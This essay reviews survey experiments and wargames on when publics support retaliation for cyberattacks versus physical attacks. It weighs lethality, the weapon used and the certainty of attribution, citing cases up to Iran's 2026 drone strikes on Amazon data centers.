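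*Terrified or Enraged?* provides better evidence on this point. It reports an experiment with 5,499 people in the United States that varied both the news about terrorist attacks and the emotion respondents were encouraged to feel. The induced anger directly affected respondents' wish to punish and their support for retaliation. Anger was also the dominant emotion in social media posts after sixteen real terrorist attacks in the United States. These findings make it likely that anger raises demand for retaliation after terrorism in general.

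The mediation analysis cannot show whether anger explains the effect of deaths, because it puts the lethal and non-lethal cyberattacks in one group. The published averages allow a rough estimate. The lethal cyberattack produced 0.39 points more anger than the non-lethal one. At 0.153 points of support for each point of anger, that would account for 0.06 points of support, about a quarter of the 0.24-point difference in support between the two attacks.

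The results by country also count against the anger explanation. Israelis were almost equally angry after the lethal and the non-lethal cyberattack (1.93 and 1.88), yet their support for strikes differed by 0.34 points. Among Americans, the deaths raised anger by 0.81 points but support for strikes by only 0.29. Something other than anger must explain much of the difference in support, perhaps a judgment about what response is proportionate.

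When nobody knows who carried out a cyberattack, it is not obvious whom angry people would want to punish. Shandler and colleagues point to research on "vicarious retribution", in which people who are angry about an attack become more punitive toward others who merely resemble the attacker. If this applies to cyberattacks, people could direct their anger at whichever foreign state seems a likely suspect.

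### Which harms short of death count

Shandler and colleagues suggest that people see a non-lethal hack as a crime rather than an act of terrorism, so they don't think of answering it with missiles. Shandler, Nadiya Kostyuk and Harry Oppenheimer later studied where people draw that line. In *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism*, 3,036 people in the same three countries each read about seven incidents and decided whether to call each one cyberterrorism. The attacker, method, motive, outcome and target varied at random.

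Compared with an attack that did no damage and hurt no one, a minor explosion made respondents 3.5 percentage points more likely to use the label, and a major explosion 5.4 points. Stealing sensitive data and releasing it publicly had a larger effect than either, at 9.0 points. Stealing millions of dollars had a much smaller effect than a major explosion or a data leak. This is consistent with the idea that people regard digital theft of money as ordinary crime, and it suggests that the thefts in Shandler and colleagues' news reports were an unusually mild example of a non-lethal attack.

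The attacker mattered as much as the outcome. Compared with an attack by a foreign country, respondents were 8.7 points less likely to call an incident cyberterrorism if the attacker was unknown and 7.3 points less likely if it was an individual hacker. They were also 9.6 points less likely to use the label for an attack on a shopping mall than for one on a military facility, although definitions of terrorism usually require civilian victims. The researchers suggest that people have heard mostly about hacks against governments, so a military target fits their idea of cyberterrorism.

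People may call an attack terrorism without wanting to bomb those responsible, and the study's list of outcomes did not include deaths, so it cannot show whether a death would have outweighed a data leak. It is evidence against the idea that the public dismisses every cyberattack that kills no one. Shandler, Gross and Canetti (2023) have since argued, in *Cyberattacks, Psychological Distress, and Military Escalation*, that judging cyberthreats by physical destruction has obscured "the human dimension of the threat".

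Leal and Musgrave studied retaliation more directly, in a conjoint experiment that varied the features of cyberattacks on Americans. Respondents generally wanted to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack. Support for harsher responses rose with both the number of deaths and the economic damage. According to Inkstick's summary, respondents thought that billions of dollars in damage warranted the same retaliation as several deaths. The attacker's motive and the type of target, such as a business, a hospital or the military, mattered less.

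A large enough financial loss can apparently raise public support for retaliation as much as a small number of deaths. This supports the broad effects-based view that people respond to harm, but not the narrower claim that only deaths can provoke them. It also fits the gradual rise in support that Leal and Musgrave report better than it fits a sharp threshold.

Leal and Musgrave's finding and Kreps and Das's can both be true if the public ranks a loss of billions alongside a handful of deaths and well below a catastrophe. In Kreps and Das's study, thefts of $3 billion and $30 billion drew far less support for airstrikes than the meltdowns did, but the meltdowns killed hundreds or thousands of people, whereas Leal and Musgrave's comparison is with several deaths. The theft in Shandler and colleagues' study, at tens of millions of dollars, would rank below a loss of billions.

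Leal and Musgrave also found that respondents wanted harsher retaliation against terrorist groups and state agencies than against individuals and civilian hackers, so even among cyberattacks, harm is not the only thing that matters. Their study included only cyberattacks, so it cannot show whether respondents would have wanted harsher retaliation for a bomb that did billions of dollars of damage than for a hack that did the same.

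### When the dead are foreigners

Deaths do not always raise demand for retaliation. In December 2022, researchers showed 1,424 Americans a scenario in which a destructive cyberattack hit an ally, with either Russia attacking the United Kingdom or China attacking Japan. Half learned that more than a hundred of the ally's citizens had died, and half read a reminder that the United States and the ally had promised to defend each other. Respondents then rated their support for a cyber response and for a conventional military response, each from 1 to 6.

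The deaths had no significant effect on support for either a cyber or a conventional response. The reminder of the treaty and the scenario with Russia and the United Kingdom each raised support for a cyber response, but not for a conventional one. On average, respondents slightly preferred a cyber response (3.37) to a conventional one (3.26).

The researchers had expected the deaths to matter, and suggested that the public reacts strongly to deaths in its own country but not to deaths in a partner's. This is plausible, and would mean that the effects-based view needs to specify whose deaths matter. But Guenther and Musgrave found in a 2022 experiment on Russian cyberattacks against a NATO ally that deaths increased Americans' support for helping the ally.

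Two features of the design may have hidden an effect. First, respondents read that the attacker might strike back at the United States in the same way. Other experiments on cyberattacks usually leave this out, and respondents thinking about missiles hitting American bases may not want to risk that over deaths abroad. Second, half of the respondents read that people had died, but the other half apparently weren't told that no one had. People can fill such a gap with their own assumptions, as Shandler and colleagues' control group shows. If many in the second group assumed that a destructive attack had killed people, the two groups were picturing similar events.

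Unexpectedly, the more people knew about cybersecurity, the more the deaths lowered their support for a cyber response. The researchers could not tell whether these respondents feared a dangerous escalation or did not believe that a hack could kill a hundred people. If the cause was disbelief, experiments about deadly cyberattacks will tend to understate the reaction to a real one, at least among people who know the subject.

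### Why the two main experiments disagree

Kreps and Schneider found a 13-point gap in support for airstrikes between cyber and conventional attacks that killed thousands, but Shandler and colleagues concluded that the gap disappears when a cyberattack kills people. These conclusions can't both be true in general, though the data behind them differ less than the conclusions do.

In both experiments the lethal cyberattack drew less support than the lethal physical attack. The gaps can be compared in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers spread around the average. The gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation in Kreps and Schneider's experiment and about a tenth in Shandler and colleagues', where the standard deviation is inferred from the published results. The margins of error are wide enough that the true gap in either experiment could plausibly be 0.15 or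 0.2 standard deviations. Much of the conflict between the findings could therefore be chance, exaggerated by the habit of reporting a result just above the significance limit as no effect.

If the difference is real, the choice of responses may explain it. Kreps and Schneider's 13-point figure is for airstrikes alone, while Shandler and colleagues averaged support for missile strikes and cyber strikes. Leal and Musgrave's respondents generally preferred to retaliate for a hack with another hack, so a lethal cyberattack might lower support for missile strikes and raise support for cyber strikes. Those changes would partly cancel out in the average. Analyzing the missile and cyber questions separately in the existing data could test this.

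The studies also described different attackers. Shandler and colleagues studied terrorism rather than cyberattacks in general, reasoning that people's response to a threat depends on how they think of the attacker. The word "terror" may bring to mind a ruthless enemy who deserves punishment whatever the weapon, which would narrow the gap. Their cyber clips also said the attacker had not yet been identified. If the physical clips did the same, respondents had equal reason for doubt in both cases. Kreps and Schneider listed doubt about the attacker among the possible reasons for their gap, so an experiment that made the doubt equal should find a smaller gap.

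Scale could work in the same direction. A derailment that kills seven people is easy to picture, but some of Kreps and Schneider's respondents may not have quite believed that a hack could kill thousands.

Differences between the samples do little to explain the disagreement. Kreps and Schneider surveyed only Americans, while Shandler and colleagues combined three countries. If nationality were the reason, the Americans in the three-country sample should come closest to Kreps and Schneider's result, but they showed the smallest gap of the three countries. Both surveys recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, so the platform cannot be the reason either. However, the American groups in the three-country experiment were so small that a gap of a quarter of a point could easily have gone undetected.

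There is also evidence that the means of attack matters when nobody dies. Shandler and colleagues found this for theft from credit cards, and the SolarWinds survey reported by The National Interest found that many more Americans favored offensive retaliation for a physical data theft than for the hack. Deaths cannot explain either difference, because neither the cyberattacks nor the physical attacks killed anyone. The version of the effects-based view in which only harm counts therefore fails for non-lethal attacks, unless respondents imagined more harm in the physical ones. It is still unclear whether the means of attack matters less as the harm grows.

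### An experiment that could decide between them

A decisive experiment would keep the target and the kind of damage the same while varying the weapon and the number of deaths. For example, malware or explosives might destroy the same building, and the scenario would state that no one, seven people or several thousand people died. Respondents in the no-deaths group would read that no one was hurt, so that they would not assume people had died. Every version would name the same attacker, with the same certainty and on the same day. Respondents would rate sanctions, a retaliatory cyberattack and airstrikes separately, and the researchers would report the ratings for each.

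The key result is how the gap in support for retaliation between malware and explosives changes as the death toll rises. A clear gap at zero deaths that nearly disappears at seven would support a lethality threshold. If the gap stayed about the same at every death toll, the means-based view would be right that the weapon matters independently of the harm. If there was no gap even at zero deaths, the differences in earlier surveys probably came from what people assumed about the damage or the culprit.

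Such an experiment would need more people than its predecessors. Suppose the true gap is 0.22 points when no one dies, as in Shandler and colleagues' results, and zero when seven people die. If answers varied about as much as in that study, researchers would need roughly 900 respondents in each of the four groups, compared with Shandler and colleagues' 360 or so per group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change in the gap.

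## The view that attribution and timing decide

Investigators may need months to work out who was behind a hack, and may still be unsure afterward. The source of an air raid is usually clear much sooner. According to the covertness view, this doubt and delay explain most of the public's restraint after cyberattacks. If so, when people quickly learned, with confidence, who was responsible for a hack, they would want about as much retaliation as for a bombing.

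### The case for covertness

Kreps and Schneider's experiment could not show whether doubt about the attacker explained the gap they found. Hedgecock and Sukin ran a survey experiment that varied the means of attack, its effects, the certainty of the attribution and its timing, so they could compare the four influences directly instead of guessing what respondents assume when they read "cyberattack".

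They found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack, and "no evidence for the effects-based approach". Covertness mattered most. *Cybersecurity, surveillance, and military retaliation* (2023), a commentary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, shows the direction of the effect most clearly. On its account, certain and early attribution raises support for retaliation. It applies the research to the Chinese surveillance balloon that began drifting across the United States on January 28, 2023. Politicians of both parties soon called for a military response, which the commentary credits to the "unequivocal, timely public attribution" of the balloon to China, rather than to the harm done by the surveillance or the unusual means.

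Balloons similar to the 2023 one had crossed American airspace before, including four times during the first Trump administration, without causing the same outcry. The means and the likely harm were much the same each time, but most Americans had never heard of the earlier balloons and so had no reason to demand retaliation. The comparison is therefore better evidence that publicity matters than that certainty does. Supporters of the means-based view could also cite the 2023 balloon, because it was a large foreign object that people could see overhead.

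The experiment is stronger evidence than the balloon. Another attraction of the covertness view is that it alone among the three views predicts less demand for retaliation after an anonymous bombing than after an equally harmful hack whose author is known the same day. Doubt about who was responsible is common after cyberattacks, but it can also follow an explosion.

Timing could matter even after people know who attacked, because anger may fade and a strike that comes months later can look like the start of a new fight rather than a response to the old one. Hedgecock and Sukin's result does not depend on either explanation. Public attribution can take months. NotPetya, a destructive malware, spread around the world from Ukraine in June 2017, but the United States and Britain did not publicly blame Russia until February 2018.

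Outside an experiment, a government has to trade speed against certainty. If it waits for better evidence, the public may have lost interest by the time it is sure, but if it acts quickly, it may be wrong. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* mentions a supposed cyberattack on a Florida water plant that turned out to be an employee's mistake.

### How sure the public needs to be

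Two further studies focus on certainty. Both use discrete-choice experiments, which resemble the conjoint experiments described earlier. Jardine and Porter (2020), in *Pick Your Poison*, found that doubt about the attacker reduces support for the more severe kinds of retaliation. They call this a paradox of attribution because doubt weakens deterrence, since attackers can hope to go unpunished, but also makes a conflict less likely to escalate after an attack.

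In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) asked 2,025 Americans how certain the government would have to be before they supported economic, diplomatic or military responses. Georgia Tech describes a typical question in which intelligence sources were 70 percent certain that China was behind one cyberattack and 40 percent certain that the United Kingdom was behind another. The scenarios also varied the proposed retaliation and the chance that the conflict would escalate. Respondents then chose whether to retaliate and against whom.

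Public support for retaliation fell as attribution became less certain. The researchers put the threshold for support at about 60 percent certainty, although it varied with the suspect's identity.

A simple calculation shows what a threshold like this implies. Suppose that a voter sees a benefit B in punishing the real attacker and a cost C in punishing an innocent country. If p is the probability that the suspect is guilty, retaliation is worthwhile when:

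p × B > (1 − p) × C

The two sides are equal when p = C / (B + C). At a threshold of 60 percent, C is one and a half times B, so the voter thinks hitting the wrong country is somewhat worse than hitting the right one is good. This is a lenient standard, since at exactly 60 percent, two in five retaliatory strikes would hit a country that had done nothing.

The single 60 percent figure also covers responses as different as sanctions and missile strikes. By the same calculation, wrongly imposing sanctions should do less harm than wrongly firing missiles, so people should demand more certainty before supporting missile strikes. Jardine and Porter's finding that doubt mainly reduces support for severe retaliation fits this, and suggests that 60 percent is too low for airstrikes and too high for milder measures.

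People were more willing to retaliate when officials were 50 percent sure that China was responsible than when they were 50 percent sure that the United Kingdom was. This gap between rivals and allies was larger among Republicans than among Democrats. Respondents may have doubted the 50 percent figure because they found it hard to believe that Britain would hack the United States. Or they may have accepted it but thought that wrongly attacking an ally would do more damage than wrongly attacking a rival, which would raise C and therefore the threshold. Jardine, Porter and Shandler favor something like the first explanation, arguing that people fall back on existing, politically shaped views of the suspect when the evidence is ambiguous. Asking respondents to estimate the probability of guilt themselves would help distinguish between these explanations.

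Officials also worry about hitting the wrong target. Kaminska (2021) argues that American restraint after cyberattacks comes from a desire to avoid risk, including the risk of blaming the wrong party.

These findings make it very likely that doubt lowers demand for retaliation. But the two discrete-choice studies included only cyberattacks, so they do not show that doubt explains why people react differently to hacks and bombs. Doubt would explain the difference only if people also assumed more of it when they read about a hack, and if the gap between the weapons shrank when doubt was the same for both. Of the experiments discussed here, only Hedgecock and Sukin's varied both the weapon and the certainty. Even in that experiment, a larger effect of covertness does not rule out a separate effect of the weapon.

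### Why "probably" did as well as "almost certainly"

Kreps and Das found otherwise in an experiment on Russian cyberattacks. Support for retaliation was about the same whether intelligence officials said Russia was "probably" or "almost certainly" responsible.

The most likely reason is that the two phrases are too close in meaning. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American standard for how analysts express likelihood, defines "probable" as 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 percent. Most of the range for "probable" is above the 60 percent threshold that Jardine, Porter and Shandler found. Ordinary readers don't know the directive, but if they read "probably" as about 70 percent, both versions of the scenario gave them enough certainty to act. To cross the threshold, the comparison would need a version below 60 percent, such as 40 percent.

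The format may also have mattered. In a discrete-choice experiment, respondents see two percentages side by side, which makes the difference hard to miss. Kreps and Das's respondents each read only one phrase and had nothing to compare it with. It appeared in the middle of a story about drained banks or reactor meltdowns, so some respondents probably remembered only that officials blamed Russia.

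Choosing Russia as the suspect also made an effect less likely. Russia is an obvious suspect, and Jardine, Porter and Shandler found that Americans rarely give rivals the benefit of the doubt. The same change of wording might have mattered more if the suspect had been Britain.

A real difference between the two phrases may also have gone undetected by chance. The 2,000 respondents were split evenly between the phrases, and about a third supported airstrikes, so the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points either way. The survey could easily have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points, but not one as large as the effect of deaths.

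However, support for retaliation was about 6 points higher when Democrats and Republicans agreed that Russia was responsible. This effect was much smaller than the 32-point difference between meltdowns and thefts, but it applied to a wider range of responses, whereas deaths raised support only for airstrikes.

Politicians were debating the question when the article appeared. Kreps and Das write that President Obama and leading Republican senators, including John McCain and Lindsey Graham, had called for aggressive measures against Russia over its hacking in 2016. Donald Trump, then president-elect, suggested that Russia's role was unclear and that retaliation was inappropriate.

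Citizens cannot check the technical evidence for an attribution, and governments often cannot publish it. Sukin and Hedgecock explain that publishing it could expose unfixed weaknesses or reveal how the government detects intruders. People therefore have to decide whom to trust. A Republican who distrusts a Democratic administration may ignore the phrase "almost certainly" from its intelligence officials but accept the same conclusion from Republican senators. If that is what happened, the 6 points are still an effect of certainty, because agreement between the parties made respondents surer than the officials' wording did.

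But respondents might instead have taken the agreement as a sign that both parties wanted to retaliate, and followed their leaders. The experiment did not vary whether the parties agreed on the response, so its results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Another version could have both parties blame Russia but oppose retaliation. If support still rose, the reason would be greater belief in Russia's guilt.

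### When the culprit is known but denies it

Deniability, like uncertainty, protects an attacker. Sukin and Hedgecock distinguish uncertainty, which concerns how sure anyone is about who carried out the attack, from deniability, which means that the attacker has arranged matters so that it can deny involvement. One can exist without the other. The United States at first denied its part in the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. In 2019 Iran denied involvement in attacks on Saudi oil plants, although video footage suggested otherwise.

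In their experiment with West Point cadets, support for a physical strike, the harshest response, depended more on who carried out the attack than on how they did it. Among cadets who read that the Iranian army had attacked American soldiers in Somalia, 27 percent wanted a physical strike on Iran. Only 7 percent did when the attacker was an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, although 71 percent of the cadets who read that version thought the group's ties to Iran were strong. After adjusting for the cadets' background and views, acting through a sponsored group lowered support for a physical strike on a state by about 21 percentage points, while using a cyberattack instead of an armed attack lowered it by about 8 points.

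This supports the covertness view only in part. Most of these cadets believed that Iran backed the group but still wanted to spare Iran. Relatively few raised the problem of proof. One who did wrote that Iranian backing was known but "we cannot necessarily prove this", so the United States would look in the wrong if it struck Iran. Others feared a wider war or thought that hitting the insurgents would send the message more safely. None of the fifty most common word stems in the cadets' explanations refers to proof, evidence or certainty, while the stem of "proportional" appears 89 times and "kill" 63 times. But the scenario told the cadets who had attacked, so they had less reason to discuss proof.

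The cadets may also have wanted to punish whoever carried out the attack, regardless of the sponsor's role. Among those who read about an insurgent group with no named sponsor, 72 percent chose to retaliate against the group and 8 percent against the state they thought most likely to be behind it. Sukin and Hedgecock cite related work by Scott Williamson, who found that people blame a sponsor less when it acts through a proxy, but want forceful retaliation against proxies as much as against their state sponsors. Using a proxy can apparently redirect retaliation to the proxy without reducing the overall demand for it.

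Even an implausible denial may reduce public demand for retaliation. *Denying the Obvious* reports experiments on actions that are covert in name only, in which the attacker's identity is evident. Denials significantly reduced Americans' support for escalation. An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon found no significant difference between denying such an action and admitting it, so the effect is not yet well established. If the effect is real, certainty about who attacked is not enough to produce full demand for retaliation.

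A government may also know who attacked its country but not say so publicly. According to a commentary from RUSI, a defense think tank, visible action in Britain often stalls when officials cannot attribute an attack publicly and together with allies, even though the government regularly acts covertly on classified intelligence. Public attribution may then become a condition for visible retaliation.

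Naming a culprit may make retaliation possible without making the public demand escalation. Someone who favors sanctions after a hack supports retaliation, broadly defined, but may still oppose anything harsher.

### Does the null result mean that deaths don't matter?

Hedgecock and Sukin's most surprising finding is that an attack's effects made no difference. This conflicts with three other studies. Deadly meltdowns made a large difference in Kreps and Das's experiment, and deaths made a smaller difference in Shandler and colleagues' experiment. Leal and Musgrave concluded that an attack's effects influence both how severe the public thinks it is and how the public wants to respond.

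Kreps and Das assigned the strength of the attribution at random, separately from the harm, so respondents who read about meltdowns were no more likely than those who read about thefts to read that Russia was "almost certainly" responsible. Doubt about the attacker therefore cannot explain the 32-point difference, which must come from something about the meltdowns themselves. Anyone who thinks harm has no influence on demand for retaliation has to explain that difference.

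The null result is easier to reconcile with the other studies if it concerns the scale of harm rather than its kind. In Kreps and Das's experiment, larger attacks raised support for airstrikes by only about 4 points over smaller ones of the same kind. An experiment that made a similar comparison could therefore show almost no effect, even if support differed greatly between attacks that killed people and attacks that did not. Leal and Musgrave also found that support for severe retaliation rises in a curve, so a study that varied severity along a flat part of the curve would show little change.

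High initial support also leaves little room for deaths to increase it. If 85 percent of people favor some kind of retaliation after a minor attack, deaths can add at most 15 points. Support for sanctions in Kreps and Das's study was also too high to rise much. Deaths might change the kind of retaliation people want without changing how many people want it, and a general measure of support would miss that.

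The null result therefore counts against the idea that demand for retaliation rises steadily with damage. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that demand jumps once an attack kills people, or that deaths make people accept airstrikes they would otherwise reject. It would cast serious doubt on those claims only if the experiment compared attacks that killed no one with attacks that killed many, measured support for physical strikes separately, and still found no difference.

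### Separating doubt from deaths

The design proposed earlier for testing the lethality threshold gave every respondent the same attacker, named with the same certainty on the same day. To test the covertness view as well, researchers would have to vary the certainty and timing along with the weapon and the death toll. In the scenarios, officials would be 40, 70 or 95 percent sure of the culprit and would name it within a day or after six months.

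The levels of certainty need to fall both above and below the 60 percent threshold. Some respondents should read words such as "probably" instead of percentages, which would show whether wording explains the disagreement between Kreps and Das and the later studies. The suspect should sometimes be a rival and sometimes an ally. At the end, respondents should say how likely they thought the suspect was to be guilty and how much damage they had pictured, because they may not believe the figure in the scenario.

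Suppose that when officials are 40 percent sure who attacked, support for airstrikes is 13 points lower after malware than after explosives, and that this gap disappears when they are 95 percent sure. A 13-point gap is as large as the one Kreps and Schneider found. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, researchers would need roughly 460 people in each of the four groups (malware or explosives, at 40 or 95 percent certainty). If greater certainty only halved the gap, they would need about four times as many.

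If the gap disappeared at 95 percent certainty, doubt would explain why people respond less strongly to hacks, and the means-based view would lose most of its support. If the gap remained even when respondents themselves were equally sure of the culprit, the weapon itself would matter. If deaths raised support for airstrikes by 20 or 30 points at every level of certainty, the covertness view would be right that doubt matters but wrong that harm does not. Deaths might also affect what people want done only once they are fairly sure of the culprit.

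## Whether physical attacks that kill no one are treated like cyberattacks

A drone strike that wrecks the computers in an empty building is a physical attack, but like a typical cyberattack, it kills no one. This makes it a good case for separating the effect of the weapon from the effect of deaths.

In their strictest forms, the three views predict different levels of demand for retaliation after the strike on the empty building:

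| View | Compared with a drone strike that kills people | Compared with malware that does the same damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Means-based** | About the same | Higher |
| **Effects-based** | Lower | About the same |
| **Covertness** | About the same, if people are equally sure of the attacker | About the same, if people are equally sure of the attacker |

The main surveys on cyberattacks barely test these predictions. Even the non-lethal physical attack in Shandler and colleagues' study was a theft that destroyed nothing. Research on military aircraft provides better evidence, because an attacker can destroy an aircraft with or without a person inside. But it covers only the first comparison, between lethal and non-lethal attacks with the same weapon.

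### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) begins with this contrast. It suggests that the crew mattered, but the jet was also the second Russian aircraft Turkey had shot down in two months, and Russia might have reacted more harshly to any second loss.

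Lin-Greenberg ran wargames that differed only in the aircraft attacked. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played a US military planning cell and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia fires a missile at an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, a neighboring US ally. Four teams read that the missile had destroyed an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read that it had destroyed a crewed MC-12 Liberty and killed all four people on board.

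All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. The sample is very small, but the split is hard to attribute to chance. If the same three teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would give all three the crewed aircraft.

The drone teams still wanted to respond, but they thought that airstrikes might kill Katunians and start a wider conflict. One officer's team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams' proposals included condemning Katunia at the United Nations, threatening sanctions, escorting future drones with fighter jets and flying a show of force near the border. One team threatened strikes if Katunia attacked again. Even though nobody had died, three of the four drone teams worried that a weak response would damage America's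 reputation, as did two of the three teams that lost a crew.

Anger differed more clearly. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and none of their teams discussed punishing Katunia. Two of the three teams that had lost a crew did discuss punishment. Players on those teams considered sanctions and cyber operations but generally thought them too weak a response to the deaths of American personnel. Two teams also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies, a practical reason to use force that would not exist after an attack on an empty building.

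The strict means-based view cannot explain these results, because the attacker used the same missile in every game. Deaths are the obvious explanation, although the aircraft also differed in price. Lin-Greenberg puts an MC-12 at $17 million and a Predator at just over $4 million. The teams that lost a crew did not mention money, so price probably mattered little to them. But the Predator's low value may have made the other teams more relaxed about losing it. One player called it "a mostly disposable asset", and another joked that Katunia was helping the United States to retire its older drones.

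Few people would say that about a data center worth billions of dollars. Leal and Musgrave's respondents equated billions of dollars in damage with several deaths, so a large enough loss of property might provoke a response that the loss of a Predator did not.

### When the pilot survives

The wargames could not show what would happen if an attacker destroyed a crewed aircraft without killing anyone. Lin-Greenberg tested this in a survey experiment with 158 US military officers. As in the wargames, a rival shot down an American aircraft. It was either a drone or a crewed plane whose pilot was killed, rescued or captured. Officers picked one of five responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site.

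On average, officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot survived. Lin-Greenberg concludes that officers respond to more than deaths and see crewed and uncrewed aircraft as different in kind.

This is a problem for the narrow form of the effects-based view, in which only deaths count. Capture is a serious harm in itself, so the scenario in which the pilot is rescued is the better test. That scenario and the drone scenario involve the same weapon and no deaths.

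One explanation is that people care about the danger to human life as well as the outcome. Anyone who fires a missile at a crewed plane is either trying to kill the pilot or willing to, and a rescue does not change that. If this is right, people's reaction to an attack on a building should depend on whether they think the attacker was willing to kill someone. A drone strike that hits a data center during a shift and happens to miss everyone is like a missile that hits a crewed plane whose pilot ejects. A strike on a building that the attacker knows to be empty is more like shooting down an uncrewed aircraft. Survey respondents who are told only that "no one died" have to guess which kind of attack it was.

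The survey was too small to measure the difference precisely. If the four versions were equally common, about 40 officers read each one, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. A rescued pilot may therefore still provoke somewhat less demand for retaliation than a dead one.

Officers may also react differently from the public because they have professional reasons to regard drones as replaceable and to feel strongly about losing pilots. Both studies involved military aircraft deployed abroad, and Lin-Greenberg notes that attacks on the homeland may provoke hatred as well as anger. Civilians might be angrier about a ruined building in their own country than officers were about a lost Predator.

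Lin-Greenberg expects repeated attacks on drones to provoke stronger responses, especially once the losses make military operations difficult. In another wargame, he found that players could be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation. Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. If the public demands little retaliation after the first attack that kills no one, more such attacks could therefore follow.

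### What provokes people besides a death

Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, studied the public. In February 2016, they recruited 1,761 Americans on Mechanical Turk and described a dispute between the United States and China over access to the East China Sea. Respondents then read about one of four incidents or, in the control group, about none. The researchers asked how far the United States should go to assert its claims:

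| Incident | American deaths | Would support military force |
|---|---|---|
| **None (control)** | 0 | 40% |
| **Chinese and US planes nearly collide** | 0 | 46% |
| **Chinese and US planes collide** | 1 | 58% |
| **China shoots down a US plane** | 1 | 64% |
| **US plane crashes in a storm** | 1 | No significant change from control |

The attack raised support for force by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would accept at least a low risk of war from 42 to 58 percent. Dafoe and colleagues calculate that the attack's effects were six to ten times as large as the effect of telling respondents that the US military was superior rather than inferior to China's in the region.

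A death alone is not enough to provoke people. Respondents became no more willing to fight after the storm killed an American pilot on duty in a disputed area, presumably because there was nobody to blame. The effects-based view should therefore be about harm that an adversary causes rather than harm in general.

The collision is the most informative incident. In both the collision and the near miss, a Chinese plane made several dangerously close passes, so respondents had much the same evidence about China's intentions. The collision still raised support for force by 12 points. But it both destroyed a plane and killed its pilot. A version in which the pilot ejected safely would have shown how much of the increase came from the death.

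The near miss comes closest to an attack without casualties, but it did no damage. Support for force was 6 points higher in the near-miss group than in the control group. With about 350 people in each group, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the near miss may have had no effect.

Respondents' reasons suggest how an attack that kills no one might differ from a deadly one. After reading about the attack or the collision, they gave more weight to punishing China and honoring the dead pilot, and less to the risks of war. If an attack only destroys a building, there is no one to honor, but people may still want to punish the attacker. Respondents who read about the attack also expected about ten more future American deaths than the control group. A strike on an empty building could provoke people in the same way if they saw it as a sign that the next strike would kill.

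Dafoe and colleagues attribute provocation to concern for reputation and honor, which makes it harder to back down after an attack. Their review of historical cases suggests that incidents are more provocative when they are aggressive, damaging, public, intentional and insulting, and above all when someone dies. An openly launched drone strike on a data center could have all of these features except deaths.

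Some historical cases suggest that deaths are not necessary to provoke public anger. In the XYZ Affair, French officials demanded bribes from American diplomats, which infuriated Americans and increased support for a strong military although nobody was hurt. The sinking of the USS Maine in 1898 counts against the strictest form of the covertness view, because Americans were outraged at Spain before anyone knew whether the sinking was an attack or an accident. But sailors died on the Maine, so the case cannot show whether people would be as quick to blame a suspect if an attack had only ruined machines.

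Leaders also influence whether an incident becomes a provocation. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in China which found that leaders who invoke foreign provocations face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough. A government that wants to avoid a fight therefore has reason to say little. Lin-Greenberg points out that saying little is easier after losing a drone than after losing a crew, since a drone leaves no prisoners or bodies. Keeping quiet about the loss of a data center would be harder if it shut down banks and payment systems.

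### The American drone that Iran shot down in 2019

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Tensions were already high because President Trump had withdrawn the United States from the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear program. Trump prepared to strike Iran in response, then called it off.

He explained on Twitter the next day that a general had told him the strike would kill 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. He also stressed that there were no American casualties, saying "We had nobody in the drone" and that a death would have made "a big, big difference".

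The absence of American deaths and the expected Iranian deaths were separate reasons for restraint. The first made the original attack less serious, which fits the effects-based view. The second was an objection to the response itself, and would have been a reason to hesitate even if Americans had died. Trump linked the two through proportionality. But if planners had found a target in Iran with no one nearby, the second reason would have disappeared, while the first would have remained because the drone was unmanned.

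The World (2022) gives more weight to the first reason, arguing that the destruction of the Global Hawk did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. That may be right, but Trump's public explanation is limited evidence of his motives. Presidents give reasons they expect the public to accept, and he may also have wanted to avoid a war for reasons he did not emphasize. His explanation does show that he thought Americans would accept the lack of casualties as grounds for holding back.

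The United States retaliated for Iran's missile attack with a cyberattack. The missile attack was physical and there was no doubt that Iran was responsible, but that was not enough to produce a physical response. However, Trump came close to bombing Iran over an unmanned aircraft, so the absence of deaths did not rule out force.

### The Amazon data centers that Iran hit in 2026

The first major test involving data centers came on March 1, 2026, during the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran in February. Iranian drones hit facilities belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents computing power and storage to other organizations. Fortune (2026) reported that drones directly struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone damaged a data center in Bahrain by landing nearby.

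According to AWS, the strikes damaged the buildings' structure and disrupted their power supply, and firefighting caused water damage. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported that the outages affected businesses, financial institutions and government entities. In September, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that AWS could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies.

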